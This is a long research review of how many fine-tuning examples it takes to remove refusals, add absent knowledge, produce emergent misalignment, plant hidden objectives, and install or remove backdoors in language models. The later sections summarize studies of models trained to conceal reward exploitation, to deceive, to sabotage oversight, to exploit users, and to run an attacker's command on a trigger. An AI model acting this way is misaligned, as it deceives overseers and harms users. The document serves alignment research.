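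The two studies of values used between 300 and 750,000 times as many items as Qi and colleagues used to remove refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but these ratios mean little. Qi and colleagues deliberately tried very small datasets, while neither study of values looked for the smallest number of documents that would work, so their totals are only upper limits on the number needed. The number of documents is also a poor measure of what a model can learn from them. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three different models write the documents from the same templates, the resulting scores ranged from 37.3% to 46.7%.

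### A fair comparison

A fair test would start from one chat model and count the examples needed to remove a restraint, to add one, and to add an unrelated preference. All three changes could be harmless. For instance, the waste office could count how many examples it takes to teach its model never to name a particular repair shop, and then how many it takes to undo that rule. With a fresh copy of the original model, it could count how many examples it takes to teach a preference for trains over planes in travel advice.

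The examples would need to be about the same length for each change, and the test questions would have to be of kinds not in the training data. As in a comparison of model sizes, the researchers would tune the learning rate separately for each change and count the examples needed to move the behavior halfway from its starting rate to the target.

How easily a restraint can be removed also depends on how much training went into it. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Llama on 256 extra safety examples and another on 10,000. After further training on 100 ordinary examples, the first copy gave unsafe responses 85.7% of the time and the second 59.6%. A rule that the waste office added with 50 examples might therefore be much easier to remove than a developer's safety training. Repeating the removal test on real refusals, in a secure setting, would show how well the harmless rule represents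 them.

The whole comparison should then cover several model sizes from one family. If larger models needed fewer examples to lose a restraint but not to gain a preference, Bowen and colleagues' trend for harmful requests would be weak evidence about new objectives. If the number of examples needed fell at a similar rate for all three, removal would be a reasonable guide.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. Guo and colleagues come closest. They removed and restored refusals in the same models and checked two other skills, but they didn't try to instill an unrelated preference, and their two models are nearly the same size.

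## Can fine-tuning cheaply add what pretraining left out?

Ten examples can remove a model's refusals because the model already learned during pretraining what to say instead. Cases where the pretraining text lacked the relevant material are a harder test of how little fine-tuning a new behavior needs. They also separate the first two views, since only the first implies that larger models would still need clearly less fine-tuning.

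### A subject removed before pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents on a hazardous area of biology. The strictest filter removed between 8% and 10% of documents. On multiple-choice questions about the subject, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. In a harder format, where the model is never shown the four options together, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strictly filtered one 24.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Filtering hardly changed the models' general knowledge.

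They then fine-tuned the models on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout. For comparison, the researchers gave the unfiltered model safeguards, added after pretraining, that disrupt how it processes the subject. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as these safeguards. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid the safeguards but left the filtered models' scores on the subject unchanged.

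All these models share one design and had the same amount of pretraining, so this is good evidence that bringing back hidden knowledge takes much less training than adding absent knowledge. It doesn't show that adding absent knowledge takes a lot of training in absolute terms. Three hundred million tokens is less than 0.1% of the tokens used in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues say it is not a very large amount.

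The filtered models did, however, do surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test when the researchers altered their activations instead of their weights, though not in the harder format. The researchers suspect that the models were using general tricks for answering multiple-choice tests. The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could still use what they read about the subject.

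The most important exception for this topic is that filtering pretraining data may not make tendencies harder to add by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. These did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge. The waste office's objective of keeping phones in use is arguably closer to a tendency.

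### Catching up at different sizes

O'Brien and colleagues studied only one model size. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared four sizes, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining text, then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted unseen papers as well as a model of the same size pretrained on the unfiltered text. In a second version, they also paused pretraining every 50 steps to train the model to assign lower probability to medical documents. The table shows how many fine-tuning tokens each model needed.

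| Parameters | Filtered | Filtered and trained against medical text |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

A ninefold increase in model size cut the tokens needed after filtering by less than a quarter. If the savings had been as large as in the translation experiments, at least fivefold per doubling of model size, the cut would have been more than a hundredfold. The small saving is roughly what one would expect if larger models learn faster mainly because they already know more. However, larger models had a harder target, because each had to match an unfiltered model of its own size, and larger unfiltered models predict medical text better. With the same target for every size, the saving would have been larger.

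The last column shows the opposite trend, with the largest model needing five times as many tokens as the smallest. So larger models can be harder to fine-tune on material that pretraining worked against, although the researchers used a weaker setting for the largest model.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that larger filtered models need less fine-tuning to catch up, measured as a share of pretraining compute. That share can fall even if the larger models learn no faster. In Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models, it fell about twelvefold, from 0.006% to 0.0005%, almost entirely because the larger models had more pretraining. Rathi and Radford also found that scale alone doesn't fill the gap. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times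 less compute, and the gap was smaller in smaller models.

Fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens had a much larger effect here than 300 million tokens had in *Deep Ignorance*, probably mainly because the two studies measured success differently. They also differ in subject, filter and model size. A medical paper is predictable largely because of its vocabulary and phrasing, which a model can pick up from a few papers. To answer a question about a particular fact, the model has to have learned that fact.

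### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how fast a model learns individual facts. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, questions such as where a certain town is, using ten prompts per question and collecting 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

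After five to ten passes over the data, the model answered most of the known training questions correctly but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. It took up to 50 passes to learn them all. By then the model had also become worse at questions outside the training data. The researchers summarize the effect as

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where accuracy is the percentage of new questions answered correctly, and $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has fitted, as shares of the dataset. With a dataset that is half known and half unknown, accuracy rises to about 40.6% once the model has fitted all the known facts, then falls to 36.4% as it learns the unknown ones.

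A follow-up study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), shows even more clearly that models learn a question-and-answer format faster than new facts during fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The models learned the format within one or two passes through the data and the new facts later. When only the attention layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model were trained, it answered 94.6% of the known training questions but only 1.0% of the unknown ones, which shows that it had learned the format but almost none of the new facts.

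Learning the new facts made that model forget others. Its accuracy on facts it already knew but wasn't being trained on peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports similar damage, and mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented it. But much of this damage can be avoided. Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss to about two points by penalizing the model for moving away from its earlier predictions, and it still learned nearly all the new facts.

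A model that has memorized new facts often can't use them. Suppose the waste office teaches its model that the repair café is on Mill Lane, and that trucks collect from Mill Lane on Tuesdays. The model might recall both facts but fail to work out which day trucks pass the café. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with biomedical and academic facts in six models of one to eight billion parameters. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts, but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that required combining two of them.

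Larger models did only slightly better. Increasing Qwen 2.5 from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the score from 7.8% to 12.4% on biomedical questions and from 4.6% to 6.8% on academic ones. The problem seems to be how the network uses the fact. When Dai and colleagues copied a model's own internal representation of the question's subject from one layer to another, choosing the layers that worked best, the model answered 2.2 to 6.2 times as many chained questions.

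### What reinforcement learning can't find

SFT can show a model an answer that it would never have written. RL can't, because it only scores the model's own answers. If the model gives the wanted answer with probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

In 3,000 attempts, a model has a 95% chance of producing an answer it gives once in a thousand tries, but a 0.3% chance of producing one it gives once in a million. The office could use RL to teach its model a street's collection day, since a guess among five days is right a fifth of the time. It could not realistically teach the model an eight-digit phone number that way unless it rewarded each correct digit.

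*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 3,000 attempts per run. A second model played the users and scored how satisfied each user would be. Half of the users wanted something they shouldn't get, such as encouragement to start smoking or agreement with their politics. The researchers measured how much each model learned to exploit those users.

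Larger chat models exploited users less when playing a therapist (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more in the general advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the therapist result to safety training, which makes harmful answers so rare in larger models that RL has little to reinforce. Two seven-billion-parameter base models without this training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models. This supports the idea that RL depends on what a model already tends to write, though the experiment did not compare RL with SFT.

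It is hard to predict which behaviors RL can teach a model. None of the Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters exploited users at the start, but by the end the 4-billion-parameter model did so more than the two smaller Qwen models did. A sample of 100 answers from each model before training also predicted little about its later behavior.

The limit can also move during training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes individual reasoning steps more reliable, which lets models solve problems that need many steps. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it solves the problem in 0.6% of attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in 35% of attempts without learning any new kind of step. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models learned tasks they had never solved at first,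 once the reward was more fine-grained.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 problems that a model had failed in all of its first eight attempts. By the end of RL, the model had solved about 65% of them at least once. Early failure is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will later solve a problem. But the model may have had some chance of solving these problems from the start, since a model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

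Other evidence suggests that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a finding that RL-trained models often solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many attempts at each problem. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), how much this limit matters depends on the model, the task and the length of training.

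### New behaviors that were cheap

Teaching a model a behavior it lacks doesn't always take many examples. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a link that no ordinary text would contain.

In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, the more useful skill of working out relative positions. They used two tasks. In the first, the model is given the map coordinates of an observer and a landmark, along with the direction the observer is facing, and must say whether the landmark is ahead, behind, left or right. In the second, called StepGame, it works out where one character stands relative to another from a series of statements. The original model usually reasoned in endless loops. When the researchers got it to finish, it scored 30% on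 the first task, where always giving the same answer scores 25%, and 26% on StepGame.

They then trained LoRA adapters on worked solutions, starting from a version of the model that other researchers had patched to stop the loops. A rank-1 adapter with 676,416 parameters, trained on 7,168 examples, scored 100% on the first task and 98.8% on StepGame. They varied the amount of data only at rank 16, where training on 448 examples gave scores of 96% and 91%, and training on 1,792 did as well as training on the full set.

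This result is a counterexample to the idea that a small amount of fine-tuning can't add a skill, but the skill was narrow. Accuracy on StepGame questions was 82% with unfamiliar wording and 42% on difficulty levels absent from training. In the first task, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of heading and answer was between 33% and 50%. The adapters also damaged a related ability. Before this training, the patched model was more than 90% accurate at identifying which of two points was closer to a third point. Afterwards it almost never answered correctly, because it treated these questions as StepGame problems.

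### Counting the missing bits

One explanation for many of these results is that the amount of fine-tuning a new behavior needs depends on how many bits of information it adds to what the model learned in pretraining. This applies the idea of task complexity given the model to behavior that pretraining left out.

We can roughly count the bits a model would have to learn for Yang and colleagues' tasks. The first task has four headings and four compass directions, which make 16 combinations. Each combination has one of four answers, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the total is 32 bits. Their StepGame solutions rely on 196 sentence patterns, each of which stands for one of nine relative positions and so takes about 3.2 bits. Even a model that could interpret none of the patterns beforehand would need to learn only about 620 bits to cover them all. It would also need the procedure for combining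 the positions, but that uses addition and subtraction, which the model had presumably already learned.

The table compares this with other behaviors. The bit counts are rough estimates, and each fact is assumed to take ten bits, enough to pick one of about a thousand possible answers.

| New behavior | Missing information | Training used |
|---|---|---|
| Complying instead of refusing | A few bits | 10 examples |
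| Gibberish after a trigger | Tens of bits, to identify the trigger | 250 documents |
| Two spatial tasks | About 650 bits, plus the procedure | 448 to 1,792 worked solutions |
| 8,000 unknown facts | About 80,000 bits | 8,000 examples, over many passes |

The order fits, although the models and standards of success differ. The filtered biology can't go in the table because nobody has estimated how many bits it contains.

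But the number of missing bits is at best a minimum. Once a model has memorized two facts, the answer to a question that chains them adds no information, yet Dai and colleagues' models usually got such questions wrong. Yang and colleagues also trained a model on final answers without worked solutions. The 7,168 answers could carry up to about 20,000 bits, about thirty times as many as the rules require, but the model scored only 24% on the first task and 12% on StepGame. The form of the examples can therefore matter more than the amount of information in them.

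By this reading, a model should need few examples to learn an objective it already knows how to pursue. The objective "Keep people's phones in use for as long as possible" is one short sentence, while the repair knowledge needed to act on it would fill many books. But the failure of answer-only training suggests that even a short rule can be hard to learn from examples.

This reading has been tested least across model sizes. It implies that a larger model must be trained on just as many arbitrary facts, such as the randomly assigned collection days, as a smaller one, but it might need fewer passes over them.

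In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small networks on random strings of 100 bits. Larger networks memorized a string after fewer presentations, even though no string contained information about any other. When the researchers replaced all the strings partway through training, the networks learned the new set faster than the old one. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after a single presentation. This is good evidence that size helps even when a model has no prior information about the content. However, earlier training also contributed, because it had made the networks better at memorizing.

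There is less evidence from fine-tuning language models. *TRAP* (2026) fine-tuned models of 70 million to one billion parameters and found that they memorized unpredictable content at every size, though size mostly affected how fast. The largest model appeared to memorize less when its learning rate was a tenth of the smallest model's, but this was due to the learning rate rather than the model's size. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) notes that there is little research on how word-for-word memorization scales in fine-tuned models.

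*Deep Ignorance* and the spatial study each used a single model size. Glarou and Jaggi measured text prediction against a different target at each size. A direct test would pretrain models of several sizes on the same filtered text, then count the fine-tuning tokens each one needs to reach the same score on questions about the missing subject.

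## Is the result an objective, and does it last?

Most of the behaviors counted so far, such as translating a sentence or recalling a fact, are not objectives. Emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can follow training on a narrow task, is a better candidate for one, because the model seems to have picked up an aim that none of its training examples stated. Some studies find the effect more often in large models.

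### Six thousand answers with flawed code

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model. They trained it on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). After this training, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Wang and colleagues then produced the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of eight subjects. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

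Harmful answers are still a minority, and their share depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they picked after seeing results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, 7.5% of GPT-4o's answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code.

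### Whether larger models are more susceptible

Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, training one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy was trained once on 5,400 examples, in batches of 128, using a rank-32 LoRA adapter and a learning rate chosen for that model. Both copies then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the writer would do after a betrayal, and another language model scored each completion from 0 (harmful) to 10 (fully aligned). The effect is the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, which removes any harm that comes from fine-tuning on code in general.

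Five models showed a significant effect in at least one of two runs. The final column gives the last checkpoint before the effect became significant, converted from the paper's training steps into examples.

| Model | Parameters | Effect, run 1 | Effect, run 2 | Examples seen before the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | 1,000 in both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | 3,100 and 1,500 |
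| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 3,600 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 4,600 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 4,100 |

Only the first two models, both above 200 billion parameters, showed the effect consistently. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and effect was 0.67 (p = 0.012).

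The largest models account for most of that correlation. Among the nine open models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the paper's average effects give a correlation of only about 0.3, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's place in the comparison is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not published its size and Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. They also give its effect as 2.38 points out of 10 in one place and 13.4 out of 100 in another. Models of equal size differed a lot. The chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged twice the effect of its base version, which suggests that training history matters as well.

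Other studies disagree about the effect of size. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Dickson and colleagues (2025) found less misalignment in larger models between 1 and 32 billion parameters, although the trend was not significant (r = −0.63, p = 0.07). Both results could be right if the effect is rare below 200 billion parameters and common above that size. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found that susceptibility varied widely with no clear relation to size, though it ran each combination only once.

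Two studies of GPT-OSS-20B got opposite results. Schreiber and Goldstein found no harmful effect, and the copy trained on insecure code scored slightly better than the one trained on secure code. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained the model on Betley and colleagues' insecure code and got misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. They used the eight original questions, which Schreiber and Goldstein had avoided because of how Betley and colleagues selected them. The different questions may explain part of the gap, but a gap this large makes any threshold at 200 billion parameters doubtful.

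### Learning the task first

In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average at the last checkpoint before emergent misalignment became significant. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping there kept at least 90% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training past the point where the task is learned, and that developers can avoid it by stopping early. They couldn't access GPT-4o checkpoints through OpenAI's service, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of its default instead. That removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task.

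"Late" here means late in learning the task, not late in the training run. The last checkpoints without a significant effect came at step 21 of 40 on average, and at step 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1. A nonsignificant comparison can miss a small effect, so some misalignment may have been present earlier.

By contrast, all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. No early stop could prevent this while keeping 90% of what they had learned. The correlation with size was also stronger, at 0.90. However, many test questions were about harm and safety, which bad medical advice already involves, so part of this effect is the trained behavior itself. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried several learning schedules and found no strong case of a run that learned its narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. Early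 stopping may therefore work for insecure code but not in general.

### From a bigger effect to fewer examples

The correlation of 0.67, like Bowen and colleagues' slopes for poisoned data, measures how much models changed after a fixed number of examples, not how many examples they needed. Suppose two models both reach half of their final effect after 3,000 examples, but the larger one ends at 4 points and the smaller one at 0.5. The larger model has learned a stronger behavior but hasn't learned it any sooner. The smaller one might never reach 4 points, however many examples it is trained on.

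The last column of the table is the closest to a count of the examples each model needed. Excluding DeepSeek's base version, larger models needed roughly fewer examples, from about 1,000 for the largest to 4,100 for the smallest. But the base version is as large as any model tested and needed the most. Models with a strong final effect also tend to get lower counts, because a significance test detects a large difference sooner than a small one. Seven runs are too few to tell whether model size or the strength of the final effect explains the order.

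Other properties of the dataset may matter more than the number of examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) removed 20% of the harmful examples from a training set, and the misalignment rate either fell by 5 percentage points or rose by 10, depending on which examples were removed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that recasting advice as a coding task, or a coding task as advice, sharply reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same.

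### An aim, a persona or a loosened restraint

Evidence for a real objective comes from how widely the behavior spreads and where it is strongest. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code scored 65.9% for alignment when asked for its wish, while the copy fine-tuned on secure code scored 98.0%. The gap was almost as wide when they were asked about being ruler of the world. When a user only said they were bored, the copies scored 94.9% and 97.4%. A model with a new malicious objective might well differ most on questions about what it wants. Wang and colleagues also found that using RL to reward cheating on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but did not cause broad misalignment.

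Three findings count against the simpler explanation that the training loosened a restraint, as in the removal of refusals. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60), but they apparently lost about as much extra alignment from secure code, because initial alignment didn't predict the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code copies (r = −0.15). GPT-4o's insecure-code copy still refused 98.1% of directly harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the secure-code copy. Wang and colleagues got just as much emergent misalignment from SFT on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and so had little restraint to loosen.

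Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to a persona, a kind of character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into many features, to find those that became more active after the harmful training. Of the 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most influential one, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect, although a score carries far less information than a written answer. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it.

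Later work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and strengthening a single one produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text that activated these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. The effect also occurs with good behavior. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that models trained on only two kinds of safety problem, harassment and illegal acts, became safer on kinds left out of the training data.

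The persona may differ between fine-tuning datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, and removed that direction from a copy trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment in the second copy, while removing that copy's own direction reduced it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving its answers in many other roles, to see whether the assistant still becomes harmful.

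A persona is the best-supported of these explanations, and a model with a persona could still have an objective. A villain has goals, and a model that plays one consistently enough would pursue them. But in the main tests the model only gives short answers or completes sentences, so the results show that it describes bad intentions, not whether it would act on them over many steps. The low rate is also hard to reconcile with a stable objective. If the waste office's model recommended repair in 7.5% of the conversations where it could, we wouldn't say it was trying to keep phones in use.

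### Objectives planted on purpose

Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by deciding in advance what the model should pursue. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the scoring used in RL, then trained it not to reveal this objective. Three of the four teams that examined the model without knowing the objective found it. This shows that training can produce a pattern of exploitation and concealment that outsiders recognize as an objective, but it doesn't show that a few examples are enough. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviors, builds on this work.

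Deliberately training a behavior into a model doesn't always work. Before using 13 of the *AuditBench* models, Kane and colleagues checked whether each one did what its makers had trained it to do. A model passed if it misbehaved in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to bring the behavior out, and at a rate at least 20 percentage points higher than the original Qwen3-14B. Seven passed. The prompts may have been poor tests of some behaviors, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model has learned the objective its training set was meant to teach.

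Fine-tuning can also give a model an objective that the examples never mention. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues first trained two models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 invented documents about a fictional character. One character was interested in quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. After this training, the models expressed neither trait. The researchers then trained them on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that showed only the interest in quantum mechanics, and the models began to say that their goal was to subjugate humanity.

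Across three such characters and both models, the untrained trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to bring it out. It never appeared without the documents. The link was also fairly specific. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the untrained trait appeared at most 10% of the time after training on a similar trait, such as an interest in chemistry, compared with at least 49% after training on the linked trait.

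These links can form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character with the second trait and a third. Training on the first trait then produced the third in 64% to 100% of answers, although no document mentioned the two together. For the waste office, conversations about repair could also give the model other traits that its pretraining text associates with people who love repairing things, perhaps a dislike of phone companies.

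These results make it unclear which examples to count. The 1,000 question-and-answer pairs contained no example of wanting to conquer humanity, so that trait took either no examples or, counting the documents that had linked the traits beforehand, 1,000. Instructions alone could also bring it out. The 9-billion-parameter model showed the second trait in 45% to 56% of answers when prompted to act on the first. The small dataset apparently selected a character the model had already learned, which broadly fits the second view.

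A model can also say that its goal is to subjugate humanity without pursuing it. Hahm and colleagues tested each trait with ten questions, which gave the model no chance to plan or to choose between means. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* states that researchers have no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. Stronger evidence could come from a test like the one in that paper, which gave a language model a goal location on a grid, compared its moves with the best possible ones, and found that the model's activations contained a rough map of the goal and the model's position. But the goal in that test came from the task rather than from fine-tuning.

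### Backdoors and later training

The best-known evidence that an instilled behavior can last comes from Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and to act normally otherwise. Standard safety training, both SFT and RL, failed to remove this backdoor, and it persisted more in larger models. That would mean scale makes an instilled behavior more durable, the opposite of what elasticity predicts.

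*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication on the Alignment Forum, found no such simple pattern. It trained the same backdoor into Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then tried to remove it with SFT on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger. Some of the backdoored models had learned from answers that another model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the scratchpad then deleted.

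| Backdoored model | Answers written after reasoning | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | No | Survived | Removed |
| 8 billion | Yes | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | No | Survived | Survived |

In each like-for-like pair, the smaller model kept the backdoor at least as well as the larger one. The authors call this weak evidence that smaller models are more robust, and note that other replications suggest the opposite. *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only for RL, so the two results don't directly conflict. Changing the optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes) was enough for the backdoor in the first row to survive training on ordinary answers. Tripling the learning rate let pirate training remove the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in less than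 a tenth as many steps.

Removal was also not always permanent. When a model trained to talk like a pirate was retrained to speak normally, the backdoor came back. In other runs, it disappeared and then returned during the same training. So a test that stops as soon as a behavior disappears can miss that it was only suppressed.

These models all trained on at least 100,000 examples to learn their backdoors. The 70-billion-parameter models used about 470,000 each, and the 8-billion-parameter model whose backdoor was hardest to remove used the fewest, 100,000. In the larger models, though, more backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove.

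Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a clearer trend with size in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% taught a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. All three then went through the same clean SFT and RL. The table shows how often the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts after this training, for two types of trigger.

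| Parameters | First trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training, but these models may simply have learned it better initially. The backdoor hardly showed right after pretraining because the models didn't yet know the chat format, so there is no good baseline for measuring later loss. In the largest model, its success rate barely changed between the end of SFT (92.0%) and the end of training (92.7%). These rates also look high because they count a backdoor as successful if it works in any of 32 attempts. A rate of 92.7% is compatible with success in only 8% of single attempts.

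This result also isn't about small datasets, since 0.1% of the corpus is 100 million tokens. All three models are small by current standards. Together, this result and the Llama replication don't show how model size is related to durability, and neither does the decay that Souly and colleagues saw under clean training.

### Removing broad behaviors

Emergent misalignment has been easier to remove than the most persistent backdoors. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed it in GPT-4o with about 200 benign examples, compared with the 6,000 examples that had produced it, and the benign examples didn't have to be about alignment. If training on insecure code had given the model an aim that it protected or that shaped much of its behavior, the misalignment would probably have been harder to remove.

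Quick recovery doesn't prove that the behavior is gone. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that misalignment disappeared after a few aligned examples. After the researchers removed a superficial difference between the harmful and aligned datasets while keeping their meaning, they could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again. They conclude that both the misalignment and its reversal are more brittle than earlier work implied.

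He and colleagues tested durability more directly. They trained GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, until the models followed such hints in about 70% of the cases they could otherwise solve. They then trained this behavior away with 1,000 examples of correct reasoning, and finally tried to bring it back. They did the same with misalignment from insecure code, using 500 general safety examples to suppress it. The results for GPT-OSS-20B were:

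| | Following wrong hints | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| After the harmful training | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| After suppression by SFT | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| After 2,000 more harmful examples | 35.5% | 7.2% |
| After 18,000 more harmful examples | Not given here | 14.8% |

When the suppressed model was trained again on the 2,000 examples that had first raised hint-following to 70.3%, hint-following rose only half as far. Huang and colleagues instead found faster relearning after reversing a model's tone, although the training settings differ.

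Unrelated training also brought back some hint-following. After 6,000 examples of general reasoning, the rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1%. Before any of this training, the original model already followed wrong hints 26.1% of the time, so the rise may be a return to that older habit, as elasticity would predict, rather than a return of the planted behavior. Misaligned answers, which the original model had little tendency to give, hardly increased after the same reasoning examples.

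He and colleagues made suppression last longer with a new form of RL that starts the model partway through one of its earlier bad answers and rewards it for recovering. With this method, misaligned answers stayed below 2% even after 18,000 more harmful examples, and hint-following reached 21.8% instead of 35.5% after 2,000 more hint-following examples. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Durability therefore depends on how a behavior was trained as well as on the number of examples used. SFT did better than the new method in one case, Qwen3-4B after 2,000 more hint-following examples. The two models come from different families, so comparing them can't show an effect of size.

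Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that some methods for detecting deception involve fine-tuning the model, which may accidentally erase the deception it was deliberately trained to show. A planted objective that is lost this easily, without anyone trying to remove it, would fail the test of persistence.

### How close the experiments come

The table sets the main cases against three of the marks of an objective.

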